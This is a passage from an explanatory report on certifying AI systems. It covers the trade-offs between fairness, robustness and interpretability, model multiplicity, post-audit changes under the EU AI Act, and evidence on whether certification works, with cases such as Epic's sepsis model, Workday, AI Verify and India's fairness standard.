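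| Class | Ordinary photos, normal training | Ordinary photos, adversarial training | Attacked photos, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The normally trained network got every attacked photo wrong, so adversarial training made all four classes more robust. But it also widened the accuracy gap between cats and cars on ordinary photos, from 9.5 points to 28.7. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which one class is more varied than the other, and so harder to recognise. They prove that the most robust boundary lies closer to the harder class, which reduces errors in the easy class and adds errors in the hard one.

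*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 image models that developers had trained to resist attacks. Models with higher average robustness tended to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes, and "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. The gap is a simple difference in scores, so some of the widening may reflect higher scores overall. The paper also lists several newer training methods that aim to narrow such gaps, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

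Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, study groups of people rather than cats and cars, which is closer to the hiring case. They trained two models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Neither model received the person's sex as an input. The table shows averages over three runs on unattacked data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, and a positive gap favours men.

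| Training | Model | Balanced accuracy | Selection-rate gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Logistic regression | 76.5% | 19.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Ordinary | Neural network | 78.3% | 18.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Adversarial | Logistic regression | 74.0% | 18.5 points | 17.3 points |
| Adversarial | Neural network | 77.5% | 18.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Adversarial, with a parity limit | Logistic regression | 69.1% | 9.1 points | −3.0 points |
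| Adversarial, with a parity limit | Neural network | 74.3% | 10.0 points | −8.7 points |

Adversarial training hardly changed the selection-rate gap. The true-positive gap in the logistic model rose by about 5 points, but its standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points, so three runs can't establish that the rise is real. The parity limit, which restricted the difference between men's and women's average scores, halved the selection-rate gap. It also reversed the true-positive gap, so the network became better at identifying high-earning women than high-earning men. If the bias profile allowed a true-positive gap of 5 points in either direction, the network would have failed both with and without the parity limit.

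Robustness can also help fairness. Attacks widened the selection-rate gap by about 5 points in the ordinary models, but by less than 1 point in the adversarially trained ones.

### What a readable model costs

In Rivas and Frank's results, the more interpretable of the two models was also less accurate, and the gap widened as the models had to meet other requirements. Logistic regression was 1.8 points less accurate than the network after ordinary training, 3.5 points less after adversarial training, and 5.2 points less once the parity limit applied as well. These results come from one data set and one small network, but they suggest that comparing models only after ordinary training may understate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model when a vendor promises all three properties.

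Other studies have found no such trade-off. Krishna and colleagues' logistic regression matched their neural network on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built interpretable models that predicted reoffending better and reduced the differences in error rates between groups. They also ensured that an inmate's progress in rehabilitation lowered the risk score, which is easy to check in an interpretable model. Since the trade-off evidently depends on the data, a certifier could ask the vendor to train an interpretable model too and report how both models perform on all the tests.

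### Equally accurate models can disagree about a person

Developers can usually build many models with about the same accuracy, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two versions of the CV tool each make the right decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants. If the two versions are wrong about different people, they disagree about 200 applicants, whose results depend on which version the vendor happened to choose.

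Equally accurate models can also make the same decisions based on different factors. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A bias test on those people would give the same result for both models, although the models might treat new applicants differently.

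Fairness results can vary between models that are about equally accurate. Across Rivas and Frank's three runs of ordinary logistic regression, the standard deviation was only 0.12 points for balanced accuracy but 4.8 points for the true-positive gap. Some of that variation comes from testing each run on different people. Still, a vendor could train 20 equally accurate models and submit the one with the smallest measured gap. This is a good way to look for a fairer model without losing accuracy, but the chosen model's result will be partly luck, so the assessor should test it again on new data.

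It's unclear how often multiplicity changes decisions in practice. Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than worst-case theory suggests. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally valid medical models gave some patients conflicting predictions, but that disagreement fell when models with greater capacity were also more accurate. Greater disagreement could therefore be another disadvantage of very simple models.

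Singh and Castillo's remedy is to give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the similar models produces. An employer can't give every applicant their most favourable result, because places on the shortlist are limited. But the tool could flag applicants on whom the models disagree so that a recruiter reads their CVs. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measures for finding such people and reporting the disagreement.

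A certificate for one version therefore covers one of the many models the vendor could have built. Retraining produces another, which may be just as accurate but reject people the certified version would have shortlisted.

### What can change after the audit

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, works through a case much like the CV tool. In CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Several things then change:

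| Change | Does the vendor's original assessment still hold? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for internal promotions, and adds attendance data and video analysis | Probably not, unless the assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between groups |
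| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cutoff | Unclear, although the code and training data stay the same |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated it |

Even a change in the cutoff can greatly change the impact ratio. Suppose scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and average 60 in group A and 55 in group B. A cutoff of 50 lets through 84% of group A and 69% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.82. Raising the cutoff to 65 lets through 31% and 16%, and the ratio falls to 0.51.

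Replacing the language model can also mean that a vendor can no longer rely on its old bias result. Among the models Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 favoured white names, while a small Llama model favoured Black names.

A system's performance can also change without anyone modifying it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system, that system may become more accurate, but the second will receive inputs unlike those its vendor tested. The alarms may then get worse even though both systems passed their own assessments. The same could happen to an employer that feeds CV scores into another vendor's interview software.

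### When a change requires a new assessment

The AI Act calls a change made after a system goes on sale a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Whoever made the change becomes its provider, so a retailer that turned the CV ranker into a promotion tool could take on the vendor's duties.

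The Act's definition covers a change that *does* affect compliance, while Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to one that *may* affect it, such as a new operating system. Under the narrower wording, a vendor may have to repeat its tests just to learn whether it must repeat its assessment. Another difficulty is that a provider can reduce its later duties by foreseeing more changes at the start. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act also exempts changes that the provider determined and assessed in advance.

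CERRE suggests that the Commission publish criteria and examples of changes that do and don't count. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. CERRE also cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" on product rules, under which a provider needn't repeat tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. That works well for a machine with a new guard rail, but the vendor of an AI model can't safely assume that robustness training leaves bias unaffected, so any retraining should probably lead to tests of all three properties.

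### Testing between audits

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of EN 18286, requires providers to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. They must review each system repeatedly, cover every version in the technical documentation, and monitor the system for as long as it is in use. They must also define what counts as a breach of their quality objectives. If a provider can't detect problems without the employer's help, it must explain in its instructions what the employer has to monitor, where this is necessary to reduce risk. But the clause on changes doesn't set an interval for repeating a bias test.

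The draft of 24029-3 is more specific about robustness. When an organisation adapts a neural network to new hardware, ISO/IEC recommends testing whether the change in numerical precision makes the network fail any of the original thresholds. The organisation must use its risk assessment to decide how often to test the network on new data during operation. If the network keeps learning, the organisation must assess the updated version on both the new and old data and record the results, which should show whether the network has improved on this year's CVs at the expense of last year's. A formal re-evaluation repeats the original verification and validation.

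A yearly surveillance audit can check whether the vendor did all this, but it is far too infrequent to replace it. If a tool scores two million applicants a year and a faulty release could come at any time, the fault would affect about a million people on average before the next audit. Monthly tests that reliably caught the fault would reduce that average to about 80,000.

### Monitoring, version-bound certificates and agreed limits

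Continuous monitoring finds problems soonest, but it produces false alarms. A test that wrongly signals a problem 5% of the time has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 12 monthly checks, and a 93% chance in 52 weekly ones. Some measures are also delayed, because the employer learns how well people do the job only months after hiring them.

Monitoring only the average can mislead as well. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech-recognition system designed for equal numbers of men and women whose users turn out to be 80% men. If it recognises 95% of men's words and 85% of women's, its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, although it works no better for women.

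Another option is to tie the certificate to one version, so that buyers know exactly what the assessor examined. The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme for IT products, EUCC, does something similar. Its rules, published on EUR-Lex, treat any change that may weaken the assurance behind a certificate as major, and a major change should lead to re-evaluation. But the rules also count a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as major. A similar rule for the CV tool could give the vendor a reason to delay correcting a bias problem, and a vendor that updates its tool every month might always be selling a version newer than the certified one.

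Agreeing on limits in advance avoids some of this. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards separate what providers can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes call for a formal reassessment. They also recommend putting the decision rule in writing beforehand. The EN 18286 draft describes how a provider can document planned changes, including the test methods, the numerical limits for accepting the results and the cumulative effect of several changes, but these details are optional.

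Small changes between releases can add up to a large one. If each monthly release may lower the impact ratio by up to 0.02 from the previous release, the ratio can fall from 0.90 to 0.66 in a year without any release breaking the limit. The vendor should therefore compare every release with the certified version.

Limits on group results would still allow many individual decisions to change. To catch this, an assessor could keep 2,000 CVs that the vendor has never seen, run the old and new versions on them, and allow the shortlist decision to differ for at most 60. If a release changed 150 decisions, the assessor could check which applicants were affected before the vendor sold it.

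## Whether certified organisations perform better

The case for certifying a process rests on the belief that firms with documented procedures produce better systems. Ideally, an outsider would test this for the CV tool by running the tools of certified vendors and similar uncertified ones on the same CVs. The test would check whether the certified vendors' tools had smaller gaps between groups, more accurate explanations and fewer failures. Nobody appears to have published such a study of ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't surprising because the standard is only three years old.

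The existing research is mostly about organisations. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, cites work in which adopting the standard improved firms' ethical governance of AI and their readiness for digital change. A vendor could improve on both without its tool becoming any fairer. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the company TVS SCS UK applied the standard to an AI assistant by matching the requirements to its existing management systems, including one for information security, and choosing metrics to monitor the assistant. This is useful to anyone planning to do the same, but one company's account can't show what would have happened without the standard.

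### What happened with older standards

Older management standards, such as the ISO 9001 standard for quality management, have existed long enough for researchers to compare firms that adopted them with firms that didn't. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that ISO 9001 adopters were far less likely than non-adopters to go out of business afterwards.

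Well-run firms are more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive. To account for this, Levine and Toffel used each firm's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard (its propensity score), then compared adopters with non-adopters that had similar scores. This removes the effect of differences recorded in the data, but not of unrecorded ones, such as how much a manager cares about quality. Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could keep a firm in business without improving its products.

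Selection alone can produce a large difference. Suppose 1,000 firms sell CV tools. 300 of them are careful, and 10% of their tools have a serious bias problem. The other 700 are careless, and 30% of their tools have one. Careful firms are much keener on certification, which has no effect on anybody's tool:

| | Certified | Of these, seriously biased | Uncertified | Of these, seriously biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
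| Careful firms | 180 | 18 | 120 | 12 |
| Careless firms | 70 | 21 | 630 | 189 |
| All firms | 250 | 39 (16%) | 750 | 201 (27%) |

An employer who knew nothing else about these vendors would be right to prefer a certified one, but a government that relied on these figures to make certification compulsory would achieve nothing.

The information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is probably the closest to ISO/IEC 42001, but the evidence on it is weaker. In BSI's *Benefits of ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Research Report Summary* (2013), a survey of 645 organisations that had implemented the standard, 39% reported fewer security incidents, while 47% reported a better competitive position and 43% found it easier to respond to tenders. The organisations assessed themselves, there was no comparison group, and BSI sells certification.

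Pandey's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *A meta-analytical evaluation of ISO 27001's control domains*, compares certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major data breaches. But breach counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar companies are certified. Ten certified companies among the 40 breached would be a good result if half of all similar companies were certified, but a bad one if only 5% were. Researchers also seldom know when a company invested in security, so they can't easily tell whether it did so before an incident or because of one.

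Several studies measure investors' reactions instead. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose more than market movements would explain. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found a similar rise after companies earned a certificate under Cyber Essentials, a British security scheme. Investors evidently value these certificates, but they may expect them to bring new contracts rather than fewer security breaches.

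Certified firms also differ in how much of a standard they put into practice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically, based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose. Implementation also varies under ISO 14001, the environmental standard. One factory may change how it handles solvents while another mostly writes procedures, and both can hold the certificate. Because a site's environmental results depend partly on how well it implements the standard, the certificate alone is a poor guide to pollution.

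For the CV tool, this suggests that the employer's behaviour affects how seriously the vendor takes its management system. A vendor can do the minimum if its customers only check that it has a certificate, but it has a reason to do more if they ask for last year's bias results and might leave if those are bad.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many US hospitals, released a widely used AI model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Epic's own figures for it can be compared with outside measurements made over several years. The case shows what a developer's documentation can miss, but not whether certification works, because the model came out five years before ISO/IEC 42001.

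The usual metric for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, these were the results:

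| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, which made it even less useful. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gives two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the moment they recognised it. The Michigan team used a different definition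 and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients. The case is awkward for process audits because an auditor at Epic could have found a written test, a recognised metric and a good result, all genuine. To object, the auditor would have needed to know enough about hospitals to distrust billing codes.

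A single external test isn't conclusive either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

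Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, addresses the earlier criticisms of the method, and lets hospitals adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores.

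| Who measured | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | First | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| University of Michigan, 2018–19 data | First | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Epic, three sites | Second | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions of sepsis | Second | 0.85 to 0.94 |

Epic's own figures held up this time, so a developer's documentation doesn't always overstate performance. But Dutta and colleagues got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 from the same model and the same patients by changing only the definition of sepsis. On the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected.

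A model with a good AUC can also have problems that a hospital would notice quickly. Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The score needed ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. Because the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

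The first version stayed in use despite the outside tests. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used it and 95 used the second version. Wong and colleagues found the second version better on every measure at every site. However, they tested it only after each hospital had adjusted it, and they didn't study whether it saved lives.

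### What AI firms' certificates cover

A certificate can only be evidence about a product if it covers the work on that product, and firms' announcements are often broader than their certificates. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025), the business-software company's general counsel, writes that certification validates that its "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". According to a footnote, the certificate covers only the management system supporting ServiceNow's AI, in the company's role as an AI producer and provider. The footnote also identifies the version of the statement of applicability, dated August 2025. ServiceNow deserves credit for including this much detail, which few companies do in an announcement.

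Other firms' public documents vary:

| Firm | What it publishes about its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | What a buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Automation Anywhere | The certificate, which relates to the management system "as defined by the scope" | Which products that scope includes |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Four named services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Whether the service they want is one of them |
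| Anthropic | An announcement describing policies, testing, transparency and oversight | The scope, on the certificate in its online Trust Center |
| Workday | An announcement and a blog post on its AI governance programme | The scope, and the results of any fairness tests |

The Automation Anywhere document is the *Certificate of Registration* (2025) issued by its certification body, A-LIGN. AWS also reports that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, but that doesn't show how accurately Textract reads a form. Anthropic (2025) says its certified system includes rigorous testing to verify that its AI behaves as intended, but its announcement gives no test results. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products and refers consumer users to a different page, so the same assurances may not apply to both groups.

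Certifiers can be more careful than their clients about what a certificate shows. EY CertifyPoint states on a cloud-security certificate for AWS that the certificate isn't meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because the assessment relied on samples. Audits of AI management systems rely on samples too. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes addressing this limitation for AI that controls physical machines by having the assessor add a separate diagnosis of the system, without changing the auditor's finding on conformity. The paper demonstrates this on a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

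### Workday and the Mobley lawsuit

Workday, whose software handles hiring for thousands of employers, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and is the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a large discrimination case in California. The case is a poor test of whether certification prevents bias, but it shows what evidence such a dispute needs.

Workday (2025) announced the certificate in June 2025, together with an outside assessor's confirmation that its AI programme follows a US government risk framework. The company said this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces AI risks to human rights and safety. The announcement quotes the certifier's ISO practice leader praising Workday for continuing "to set the standard for responsible AI", which goes well beyond a finding that a management system meets its requirements. Workday's blog says the evaluations validate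 its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing", but neither the post nor the announcement gives a test result.

*Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports a plaintiff's allegation that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. The ruling allows the claims to continue but doesn't mean that the judge believes them.

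Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) covers the latest steps in the case. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age-discrimination claims to sue together, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

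The outcome of the case against Workday wouldn't show whether certification works. The proposed classes go back six years, but Workday announced its certificate only in June 2025. Its announcements don't give the certificate's scope, so the certified management system may not cover all the features in dispute. Workday might also win by establishing that employers made the decisions, or that the software never scored most of the people suing.

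Among its main arguments, Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. It argues there is no evidence the software scored, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case don't include it. If that is right, nobody can use those data to calculate an impact ratio for older applicants, however good Workday's management system may be. A vendor that wanted a certificate to help in such a dispute would need records of which applicants its tool had scored, what the employer had switched on, and how results differed by age.

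### Better firms, or just better-looking ones

The evidence best fits the signalling explanation, in which certificates tend to go to firms that were already more careful or more ambitious. This accounts for the higher survival rate of ISO 9001 firms and the share-price rises without assuming that anyone's products improved. Certificates would still be useful to buyers, as in the example where the rate of serious bias was 16% for certified vendors and 27% for the others. But the signal weakens if certificates become cheap or customers start to demand them. If every careless firm in the example also got one, an employer would learn almost nothing from it.

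Certification probably also brings some real improvement, at least where customers pay attention. Levine and Toffel's matching removes some of the selection effect, and some vendors presumably find faults when they run tests they had neglected. Christmann and Taylor's results suggest that the benefit depends on what happens after the audit, so the average effect of a certificate could be small even if it is large for vendors with demanding customers.

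The more worrying possibility is that employers rely on certificates instead of testing. Suppose an employer's own test would catch 80% of serious bias problems, and employers test every uncertified tool but only a quarter of certified ones. Using the rates from the example, about 5% of uncertified tools would go into use with an undetected problem, compared with 12% of certified ones, so applicants would be worse off with certified tools even though fewer of those tools had problems before testing.

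There is little direct evidence that buyers behave like this. In an online experiment with 202 people, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* found that a certificate from an independent body softened investors' reactions to a data breach, so certificates can at least make people more forgiving. Elmer tells ServiceNow's customers that using certified AI services can help demonstrate their own commitment to responsible technology, which could encourage some of them to check less. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally, so those hospitals had no local testing for a certificate to replace.

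A certifier could help settle the question by auditing a random half of its first-time applicants straight away and having the rest wait a year. Before the second group's audits, an outside tester would run both groups' tools on the same CVs. Random selection would make careful firms about equally common in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 16% in the share of tools with serious bias, the study would need about 200 vendors in each group. A finer measure, such as each tool's impact ratio before and after the audit, could require far fewer.

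## Schemes that test the AI system itself

A trial like that would have to test the vendors' tools directly, which several existing schemes do in part. These schemes differ in who runs the tests and who decides what counts as a pass, and most still rely on documents for much of the assessment.

### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with a checklist. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), maintains the scheme. The version history in the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* runs from a pilot release in May 2022 to a May 2025 update that extends the framework to generative AI.

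The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, explainability and robustness. For each check, the company answers "yes", "no" or "N/A" and gives its evidence, usually an internal document. The online checklist for generative AI has 106 checks, of which 17 concern safety, 10 robustness, 6 fairness and only 1 explainability. The explainability check mostly requires a company that picks a hard-to-explain model to record its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs.

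The technical tests come from an open-source toolkit for models that work on images or on data in tables. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists what it measures:

| Property | What the software measures | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Eight error rates, compared across groups | Which rate matters and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Explainability | How each feature affects the predictions, using SHAP and two other methods | Whether the explanation is faithful or useful to anyone |
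| Robustness | Accuracy before and after an attack on the data, or after blurring and similar damage to images | How large a drop is acceptable |

The eight error rates are four measures and their complements, such as the true-positive and false-negative rates. The CV tool that satisfied equalised odds would show no gap on four of the eight rates and a clear gap on the other four, so its vendor could easily choose one that makes it look fair. The framework leaves that choice to the system's owner. The impact ratio, which doesn't require knowing who was qualified, isn't on the toolkit's list.

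A vendor that measures a large gap can still truthfully answer "yes" to the fairness check, because the check is whether it ran the test and documented the results. For generative AI, the framework leaves people such as the system's owner, product manager and risk team to decide whether the scores are acceptable. All of them usually work for the company under test. That company may also do the testing, since AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows either self-assessment or independent assessment.

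AI Verify is therefore more a shared set of tests than a certificate. It is still useful because the tests are public, so an employer with access to the model could rerun them and compare the results with the vendor's report. But a CV ranker built on a language model would need a different tool, Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and supports red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures).

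### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA started a pilot that came closer to independent product testing. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an outside organisation had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model, and the application had to be in use or due to go into use. Checking compliance with procedures did not qualify.

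The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Most wanted to test for accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their particular use, and harmful content. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They most often tested with data made for the application, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual cases.

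Tailoring the tests was probably the right choice for each organisation, but it makes certification harder. A test designed around one hospital's summariser can't show whether another hospital's is better, and nobody can set a common pass mark for 17 different tests. The participants evidently saw the problem, because they called for industry standards on what to test and how, and for accreditation of testing firms.

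The participants also relied heavily on language models to judge the answers, because people can't read them all. These AI judges make errors, which matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an application gives a bad answer 2% of the time. A judge that catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will report a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. The foundation therefore recommends calibrating such judges against human judgments. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Certification that needs this much expert work will be expensive.

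### The Fraunhofer catalogue and an emotion recogniser

The AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer is a long questionnaire for assessing individual AI systems. It covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. Fraunhofer finished writing it before the EU finalised the AI Act, so it can't be used to prove compliance with the Act.

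In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used it on software that classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The software was their reconstruction of a model from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They lacked the time to assess every dimension, so they covered only fairness and reliability and left out others that also carried medium risk.

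The rebuilt model was right about 54% of the time. Further testing revealed something that the accuracy figures had hidden. On average the model gave its answers a confidence of 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four emotions. The researchers then built a larger model, added training data and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. The new model was right 68.2% of the time, above their minimum of 60%, for which they give no reason. The other results were less clear-cut:

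| Test of the improved model | Accuracy | The researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 69.8% and 66.2% | Acceptable |
| Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% | Acceptable |
| People under 70 and people of 70 or over | Above 68% and 45.6% | A known limitation, left unresolved |
| Blurred photos | 54.9% | Acceptable, because the installation can avoid blur |

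The study doesn't state how large a gap would have been unacceptable. The researchers couldn't find more training photos of people over 70, and they argue that older people aren't the installation's main audience. They still concluded that the system met the fairness criteria, but that other uses would require a solution before certification. The 45.6% that was acceptable in a gallery would therefore fail in, say, a care home. I think it is sensible to judge a system by its use, but the certificate then has to state that use as prominently as the result.

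Even the apparent success on confidence is doubtful. The researchers welcomed a rise from 27% to 78.7%, but the new model is right only 68% of the time, so if 78.7% is its average confidence over all predictions, it is overconfident. A developer can also raise a model's confidence by rescaling its outputs, without changing any answers. A better criterion would be how closely confidence matches accuracy.

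The labels used as correct answers are a bigger problem. Somebody attached each one to a photograph, and a frightened person can look calm. The 68.2% measures agreement with those labels and is much weaker evidence of how well the system recognises what people feel.

Autischer and colleagues make a good case for the catalogue as a development tool, since it led them to collect demographic data and fix faults they had missed. They recommend technical testing alongside it because it relies mainly on documentation. But they built the system, set its targets and judged the results themselves, so this was a first-party assessment.

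### India's fairness score

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the Department of Telecommunications, published a standard in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes its three steps. First, the developer answers a questionnaire about the risk of bias from the data, the model and other components. The second step sets thresholds for unfair bias, and the third tests the system with metrics, scenarios and a review of processes. Agarwal works for the department, so this description comes from an insider.

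The standard combines several fairness metrics into one Fairness Score. A single number is easy for a buyer to compare, but it can hide what matters. Take the earlier CV example, in which half of group A and a quarter of group B are qualified. Suppose a simple score averages four gaps between the groups, in percentage points:

| Tool | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Predictive value | Average gap |
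|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Tosses a coin for each applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 6.3 |
| The example tool | 15 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 9.5 |

The perfect tool and the coin get the same score, and both score better than a tool that is right 80% of the time. This isn't TEC's formula, but any formula that treats these four gaps alike will give the perfect tool and the coin equal scores. A scheme can avoid that by giving some metrics more weight, but its designers then have to choose which metrics matter more, which the single score seemed to make unnecessary.

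The standard covers only data in tables and models trained on labelled examples. A CV tool that adds up points might qualify, but one that sends CVs to a language model wouldn't. TEC is working on extending it to images, text and large language models, and on a similar standard for robustness. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) explains that fairness matters to a telecoms body because biased AI in a 6G network could give people worse access depending on where they live or which device they use.

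Certification had barely begun when Agarwal and Nene wrote. The government was funding a testing tool called Nishpaksh, and there were proposals for voluntary assessment labs run by universities, because universities have fewer commercial conflicts of interest. India has a way to calculate a rating but apparently no established body yet to certify it.

### China's question banks

China has gone further in writing pass marks into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers generative AI services for the public, chiefly those that could influence public opinion, and supports the government's registration and testing of them. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement, discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy.

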